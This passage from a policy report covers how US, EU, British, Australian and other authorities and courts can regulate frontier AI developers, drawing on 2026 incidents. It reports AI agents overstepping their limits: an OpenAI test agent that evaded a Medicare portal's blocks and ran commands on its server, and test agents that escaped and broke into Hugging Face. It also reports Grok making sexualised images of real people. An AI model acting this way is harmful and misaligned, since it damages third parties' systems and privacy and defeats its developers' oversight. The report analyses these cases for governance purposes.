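The leading attempt at a national standard began as a 269-page draft that House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected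 that the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter opposing the three-year block.

On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeat California's definitions almost word for word, which supports Fiefia's point about state experiments.

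The bill would also create a power that the states lack. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, so at least in such emergencies, a defined procedure would replace the improvised approach that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

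Section 9(b), as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" covering risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The sponsors' promise of a single national standard suggests that they want the ban to cover existing laws too, although the word "new" might seem to spare them. The bill would not affect general laws or state rules on protecting minors, government purchasing or the companies that deploy AI.

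On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that would use floor preemption instead, overriding state laws weaker than the federal one but keeping more protective laws in force. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 72 hours, for instance, California's 15 days would no longer be enough, but another state could still require a report within 24 hours.

Most comparisons would be harder than this. A state might set a shorter deadline but define an incident more narrowly, and someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. A judge could compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole, and the two methods might give opposite results. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear how her bill would settle this. A floor would give CCIA only part of what it wants, because companies would still have to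 comply with the laws of any states that chose to go further.

### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress unless it passes first. It was referred to two committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no progress after that. Trahan may continue without Obernolte, who has not endorsed her changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

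The new majorities make a broad ban on state AI laws unlikely, but passing a federal floor will be harder than blocking a ban. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and, if every House seat is filled and every member votes, about 31 House Republicans. Trump might sign a bill that gave companies a single standard in return for stricter duties, but a floor would give them little certainty because states could still set stricter rules. None of the three speakers at the December panel expected Congress to enact a comprehensive law within a year.

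Democrats will also be able to issue committee subpoenas without the president's approval, and several incoming chairs have already promised investigations. They could use the subpoenas to find out what the Commerce Department knew when it acted against Anthropic, or why a developer delayed reporting an incident.

The states may move faster than Washington. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. This gives supporters of frontier laws more states where they could try to pass them. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those states have no frontier law like California's, but their attorneys general can investigate AI companies under general consumer protection law.

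In Utah, Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the coming session, this time as a senator. Legislators there are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

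## What can governments do about AI models built abroad?

Most governments are market states, whose main leverage over a frontier developer is access to their customers. Among them, the European Union has the largest market and the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act applies directly in all 27 member countries and covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

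According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, national authorities enforce most of the Act, but the European Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models and acts through its AI Office. An Irish or German regulator therefore cannot open its own case against OpenAI or Google under the rules for those models.

### A case under the AI Act

Suppose a Californian developer trains a model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and wants to sell access to it in Europe. The model is too small for the three American state laws on frontier models, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Above that threshold, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which roughly means that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic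 risk.

The developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or becoming aware of meeting it, the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Notification can come before training ends, because developers reserve computing power in advance and should know how much they will use. The developer may reply that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to show this from what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

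Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. These extra duties apply even if the provider publishes the model's weights. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

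Suppose the AI Office hears that criminals have used the model to break into hospital networks. It can start with a "structured dialogue" with the developer or go straight to a formal request for information. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 91*. The developer risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

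If the developer's answer is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. American testers have no equivalent right and depend on the developer's consent.

*Article 93* says the European Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall does not repeat this condition, but every measure has to be "necessary and appropriate". A developer could ask the EU's courts to decide whether a recall met that standard.

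Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a developer with many European customers, losing access to the market might cost more than either fine.

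### What Brussels has done so far

The Commission has used the mildest of these powers, requesting information, and has publicly threatened to use the strongest. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent the first requests that month. Mätzler, who writes as a representative of model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

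Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to some of the world's leading developers and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Arab48 links these replies to safety, but according to Mondaq's more detailed account, most of those companies were answering questions about copyright and training data.

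The Commission's tone hardened as more became known about the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

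The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has set up a complaint tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful, since outsiders are unlikely to ask the right question about a model that only the company's staff have seen.

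A request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law. By early December, the Commission did not seem to have recalled a model or fined a provider, which is not surprising after four months. But it has shown that it will fine American technology companies. In July, it imposed €890 million in penalties on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, kept the timetable for general-purpose models but postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Companies that build frontier models therefore came under supervision before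 many of the companies that use them. General-purpose models already on the market when their duties began in August 2025 get a transition period, so the AI Office has to check a model's launch date before deciding which duties apply.

### Models that never reach the market

The Act's main limit is that it covers a model only once a company places it on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before then. A company could train a very capable model in California and use it for a year to design the next one, with little or no obligation to the AI Office.

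Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is partly right to say that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess dangers from the model's development, sale and use. Once the model is on the market, or clearly on its way there, the AI Office can ask what happened during development. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is probably true of models whose developers intend to sell them in Europe.

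The Act's reach is much less clear for a model that a company keeps to itself. One of its recitals (explanatory passages that cannot override the binding articles) exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. The definition also leaves a gap, because a company that uses an unreleased model to run its ordinary business is not obviously doing research. Only a court could settle how far the Act covers such models, and the AI Office would first have to learn that the model existed.

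An unreleased agent being tested in California might break into a Belgian hospital's computers. If the developer later sells that model in the EU, the AI Office can demand an explanation and restrict the model if the danger remains. If the developer never sells it there, the AI Office can ask whether the developer's other models have the same fault, but it has little power over the model that did the damage. Belgian prosecutors could still investigate the break-in as a computer crime.

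A recall only takes a model away from customers, so it would not have stopped the incidents of summer 2026, which involved agents still in testing or training. The Commission declined to say which of the models were available in the EU, although its powers over a model depend largely on whether it is available there.

The AI Office may learn more than it can legally demand, because a developer with large European sales has good reason to answer questions about an internal model even if its lawyers think it could refuse. This informal leverage is much weaker for stopping a training run, which might be worth more to the company than a year of European revenue.

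### Britain tests but does not compel

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release, when the EU's AI Act hardly applies. But developers can withdraw their cooperation. If the institute finds something alarming, it can tell the company and ministers, but it cannot delay the release.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but Britain still has no statute that deals with frontier AI. Regulators instead apply existing laws. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine an online platform up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Online Safety Act, and it can ask a court to block the service. That law covers illegal and harmful content, so it would be of little use against a model that is good at breaking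 into networks.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill, but the committee cannot require the government to introduce one. Such a bill would also have to deal with discrimination, surveillance and much else, and could easily take years.

A much shorter law could give the institute a right to test a model before its sale in Britain and require developers to report serious incidents. The usual objection is that companies forced to cooperate might share less beyond the legal minimum. But a government most needs powers over companies that don't want to cooperate, and the present arrangement works less well with them.

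### An agent in the Medicare portal

Australia had an AI safety institute but no AI regulator when one of these incidents involved its government. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

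The agent found a way around the portal's blocks on certain information. OpenAI later said that the agent, without an account or password, had used the public reporting page to send instructions that the server carried out. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

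The privacy consequences were minor, as Australian ministers acknowledged. The slow response was more worrying. The dates below come mostly from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
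| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

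OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It took another 29 days to notify Australia, and emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

A reporting law would address only part of this delay. The deadline in such a law usually starts when the company learns of an incident, so a 72-hour limit could have removed almost all of the 29 days after that point but none of the 54 days before it. Shortening the earlier period would require a duty to monitor agents while they run. A reporting law also depends on the government reading reports promptly. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that AI had cut the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it from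 about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, leaving a report unread for 36 hours is also a serious delay.

An Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI about the incident. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, admitted that its initial responses "fell short" and said it would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Much of the detailed timeline became public through Senator Fatima Payman's request for the government's own correspondence rather than through the hearing. Australia had no equivalent way to get OpenAI's internal logs.

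### The law Australia had, and the law it wants

In April 2026, the Australian Government still held that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (*Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, 2026). The most relevant of those laws makes it a crime to access or modify restricted data without authorisation. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company".

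Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required intention or knowledge, which is very hard if the agent did something they neither ordered nor foresaw.

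Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because nobody tested the question. The federal police told the inquiry they had not started an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. Hattie said he could not tell whether anyone had committed an offence.

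Albanese ordered a rapid review by several government bodies, including the AI Safety Institute and the agency that had missed the email. On 10 November he accepted all 18 of its recommendations, but the government did not release the findings behind them. Among the measures are rules that would require AI companies to:

- maintain safety controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
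- report incidents promptly
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish their safety frameworks
- respond to changes in standards and rules

The list comes from UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which says the government will consider these obligations. Stanciuc (2026) was more definite, reporting in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that Australia will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. Albanese promised the regulator, but the recommendation on reporting asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text creates no new duty and sets no start date.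 Legislation is due in 2027.

The most interesting proposal is an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A developer could be guilty if its model did something harmful and it had not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, which would avoid the problem Hattie described. Australia has used the same design against foreign bribery since 2024. Companies that report promptly should also get some protection from penalties under the new regime, because a developer that fears prosecution has a reason to search its old logs less carefully.

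The offence would also have an advantage over the EU's approach because it could depend on where the harm happens, whether or not OpenAI had ever sold the model in Australia. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the intruding model as a prototype that bypassed its safeguards during training, which is close to the kind of model the AI Act's definition leaves out. Enforcement would still require evidence held in California and, if the company refused to pay a fine, assets within reach of Australia's courts.

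Without needing OpenAI's cooperation, the government also ordered departments to review the security of outdated systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports, and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better protected platform.

### How quickly Grok changed

The Medicare agent was never a product, so Australia could not have stopped it by closing its market. The Grok case shows what a country can do when the harm comes from a product offered in its market. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothing. Grok often complied, and the pictures spread on X.

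On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

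The company changed its product within about three weeks of the scandal's start and within five days of the first national block. It's hard to say how much the blocks contributed to the change. The company's first restriction came before any of the blocks, and X was also facing a new investigation by California's attorney general, calls for its removal from app stores and a lot of bad publicity. But the blocks gave the company something specific to negotiate about. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X introduced safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, with conditions.

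The slower tools could not have produced the January changes. The European Commission opened its own formal investigation of X over Grok under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, after the main restrictions were in place. Such cases can take years. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for unrelated breaches of the same law, two years after opening that case. A fine may influence what a company does next time, though this one evidently did not make X careful enough with Grok's image tools a few weeks later.

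Britain took only weeks after the Grok scandal to bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had already passed. The EU needed new legislation, the Omnibus, which banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, but only from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. The ban's advantage is that it applies to every company and does not depend on public anger. The January changes to Grok were also incomplete, as journalists showed when they later got it to produce sexualised images of people despite telling it that those people had not consented.

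Grok was an unusually easy case for a country regulating a model built abroad. The harm was visible without special tests, the company could switch off the feature without losing its main product, and users had other chatbots. A regulator worried that a model could design a pathogen would first have to prove the danger, probably with the developer's help.

### Countries with little to withhold

When a country blocks a model, the developer loses revenue from that country, and people there lose whatever they were using the model for. Indonesia, which has more than 280 million inhabitants, blocked a chatbot that few of its institutions relied on. A country of five million whose hospitals and ministries depend on a foreign model is in a much weaker position, because a block would barely reduce the developer's sales but would immediately disrupt those services.

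Dependence also exposes a country to decisions by the host state. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, customers abroad lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks over a dispute that didn't involve their governments. A ministry can reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier or by running a model with published weights on its own computers. The second option protects the ministry from a foreign shutdown but leaves no outside provider to watch for misuse or fix faults.

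Small states can secure their own systems, prosecute people who misuse a model on their territory, and rely on tests published by larger countries, all without the developer's consent. They may also benefit from EU rules if a developer finds it simpler to apply the same safeguards everywhere.

Governments can also set requirements through the contracts they sign as customers. A health ministry that buys access to a model can require the supplier to report any intrusion into its systems to a named official within 24 hours. This would not need a new statute, and the ministry could sue for breach of contract if the supplier failed to report. Several small countries could ask for more by buying together than any one of them could alone. But a contract binds only a company that wants the business, and it may not cover incidents outside the government's own use of a model, such as the break-in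 at the Medicare portal by an agent that was not working for the Australian government.

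## What can courts do?

A person harmed by an AI model can sue its developer even without a contract between them, and a developer can sue a government that oversteps its powers. Courts are already hearing both kinds of case, but no American jury seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot was defective or caused a death.

### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims against developers over injuries rest on negligence or product liability. Both belong to tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for harm. A negligence claim has four elements:

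- Duty: the developer owed the claimant reasonable care. Courts usually ask whether the developer could foresee that its conduct might hurt someone in the claimant's position.
- Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm.
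- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates, such as an injury or damaged property. Courts are much less willing to compensate purely financial losses.

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove a defect instead of a breach. The defect can be a manufacturing error, a flawed design or a missing warning. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm from a defect even if it was careful. But the company's care often still matters in design cases, because many US states require the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible. For a chatbot, the safer design might end a conversation about suicide and direct the user to a helpline.

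Chesterman thinks governments could meet many demands for AI safety just by making sure existing product liability law applies. US courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and a chatbot is a harder case than most software because it mainly delivers words.

### Garcia, Raine and the cases that followed

The first important ruling on this came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

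In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Accepting that defence could have blocked most claims about what a model tells its users.

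A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. The court will not decide those questions now, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The best-known ruling against an AI developer is therefore a preliminary decision by a single trial judge, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

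Raine v. OpenAI depends more on causation. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, claiming that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI had not warned them of known dangers. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argued in its defence that Raine had broken its terms of use by discussing self-harm, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help.

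The defence about prior illness is the stronger argument, since a jury would have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot. The argument about terms of use seems weak, because a company that knows teenagers will discuss suicide with its product can foresee that use even if its terms forbid it. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

Another pair of lawsuits concerns a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and both estates blame ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state-court suit by his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether the model encouraged suicide is a different question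 from whether it encouraged violence against someone else. The mother's case matters more for frontier AI, because most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would never have used the model involved.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. But in 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer about him, partly because he had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any damage.

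The largest payment by a developer so far came from a copyright case, in which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. Copyright law lets a court award damages within a fixed range for each work without proof of loss, so the authors did not face the same problems proving causation and damage as the families do.

### Evidence and orders

Before a trial, each side in an American case can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath. This process, called discovery, can reach further than many regulators' powers. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to newspapers suing it over copyright.

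The parties see the evidence produced in discovery, but others may not. Judges often seal sensitive material, as with Adam Raine's conversations, and a settlement can keep the rest private. A regulator might learn about a dangerous fault only if the evidence comes out at trial.

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, are suing OpenAI over his death and want children's access to ChatGPT limited until its safety is independently verified, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they won, a judge would in effect impose a safety test that no American regulator has imposed.

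Companies have also changed their products without being ordered to. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s because of the Raine lawsuit. Character Technologies ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Bad publicity and pressure from legislators probably contributed, but the lawsuits produced much of the publicity.

### Europe's new product liability rules

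The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or online. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and claimants will sue in national courts.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges can consider a system's ability to keep learning after its release when assessing this.

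The directive helps claimants mainly with evidence. A court can order a developer to disclose what it knows, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the developer must then disprove it. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or European representative instead.

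The directive also removes a rule that let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company whose network a model has broken into cannot. Individuals can claim only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for work.

A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This could be a powerful defence for frontier developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which proposes protecting developers from some tort claims in return for private oversight, observes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. A developer could cite that ignorance in its defence,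 though less convincingly if its own tests had shown the problem.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants outside these rules to bring fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI, and people harmed in ways the product rules leave out, must therefore rely on the ordinary fault rules of the 27 member states.

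### Who answers for the Hugging Face break-in?

All these rules may be hardest to apply when there is no customer and no product, as when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face is the clearest victim, since it had to deal with the intrusion. Its users might also have claims if they could show that the agents took or altered their private data and that this caused them a loss.

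Product liability fits badly because OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them. The EU's Product Liability Directive would not help either, since a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market. The directive also compensates only individuals, and Hugging Face is a company.

Negligence fits better. A developer that tests agents capable of hacking can foresee that an escaped agent might harm the owners of other computers, which supports a duty of care. To show breach, Hugging Face would compare OpenAI's containment with what a reasonable laboratory would have used. Causation looks fairly easy to prove, although OpenAI could argue that weak security at Hugging Face contributed to the harm.

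Damage is the difficult element to establish in a negligence claim. The cost of investigating an intrusion is a financial loss, which many courts do not compensate in negligence unless it accompanies injury or property damage. Deleted or corrupted files would strengthen the claim.

At least in California, OpenAI could not defend a civil claim by arguing that the agents acted autonomously. A state law in force since January 2026 bars that defense for anyone who developed or used an AI system. The company could still argue that it took reasonable care.

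The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would solve the problem of damage, because it lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000 in a year and counts the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. But it requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and it expressly rules out civil claims for negligently designed software. California's computer crime law also lets victims sue, but only if someone acted knowingly.

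The same requirement makes a prosecution difficult, as Hattie said of the Medicare breach. Someone who aims a hacking program at a company intends the break-in, even though the program carries it out. But no public account suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. An American company can be guilty of a crime that its employees commit on its behalf, but an employee must normally have had a guilty mind, and even extreme carelessness is not enough.

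Prosecutors could try to show wilful blindness, meaning that someone believed a break-in was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. That would have been hard to prove for the first escape. It would be easier against a company that repeated the test with the same weakness, because its managers could no longer say the result surprised them.

Judges could interpret the intent requirement loosely to cover careless developers, but that would widen an Act that is already very broad. Chesterman notes that, taken literally, people could be jailed under it for sharing a password with a spouse. Australia's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model is a cleaner solution, because legislators can limit it to developers. Until a country adopts such an offence, Spielkamp's hope of holding developers to account under existing computer crime laws looks too optimistic for incidents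 of this kind.

By early December, it appeared that Hugging Face had not sued and prosecutors had not charged anyone. Hugging Face has two years to sue under the federal Act. Such deadlines can decide even very large cases. In May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had waited too long to bring his $150 billion claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, according to Newsbeast's *Ήττα για τον Έλον Μασκ στη διαμάχη με την OpenAI*.

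### When the defendant cannot pay

Liability is supposed to make companies careful by charging them for the harm they cause. This stops working when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its developer has $100 billion in assets:

expected harm = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

expected liability = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

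The developer's expected liability is only a tenth of the expected harm, because it can't pay more than it has. If a precaution would remove the risk for $2 billion, skipping it would be careless under Hand's test, because the expected harm is $10 billion. But the precaution costs twice the developer's expected liability, so the developer can expect to save money by skipping it.

The calculation leaves out some things that make companies more careful, such as their reputation and the harm their own managers would face in the disaster. It also leaves out some that make them less careful, such as the chance that victims lose in court. If victims won half the time, expected liability would fall to $500 million.

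A government could require developers to buy insurance. If the developer in this example had to buy $200 billion of insurance, victims could collect up to $300 billion, and the expected payout would rise to $3 billion. The $2 billion precaution would then be worth taking, as long as the insurer charged less to developers that took it. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect their customers' safety measures.

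Finding an insurer to sell the policy is difficult because insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Some American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. The combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, is less than $1 trillion. The American nuclear industry shows how much coverage is realistic. Plant operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover about $16 billion per accident, and the law caps their liability at roughly that amount.

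Courts could also respond with punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award them after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, while the company can still pay. In the example, the company does not pay for $9 billion of expected harm. If the same carelessness had a 30 per cent chance of causing a small accident first, a punitive award of $30 billion after that accident would make up the difference, since 0.3 × $30 billion is $9 billion.

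American law is far from allowing this. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. After an accident that cost its victims $10 million, a court could therefore usually award at most about $90 million in punitive damages, which is 0.3 per cent of what the calculation requires. Many states also reserve punitive damages for malice or something close to it. State legislatures could relax these rules, but not the constitutional limit.

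Tort law can therefore do much better at deterring the harms in the chatbot cases, where a developer can easily pay the damages, than at deterring the catastrophes that worry advocates of an international body.

### Grounds for challenging a government

A developer can ask a court to set aside an official order. In the United States, the developer usually argues that no statute allowed the order, that officials skipped a required procedure or gave no proper reasons, or that they violated a constitutional right such as free speech.

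Arguments about statutory authority became stronger in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Before then, judges accepted an agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable. They can still consider the agency's view but no longer have to follow it.

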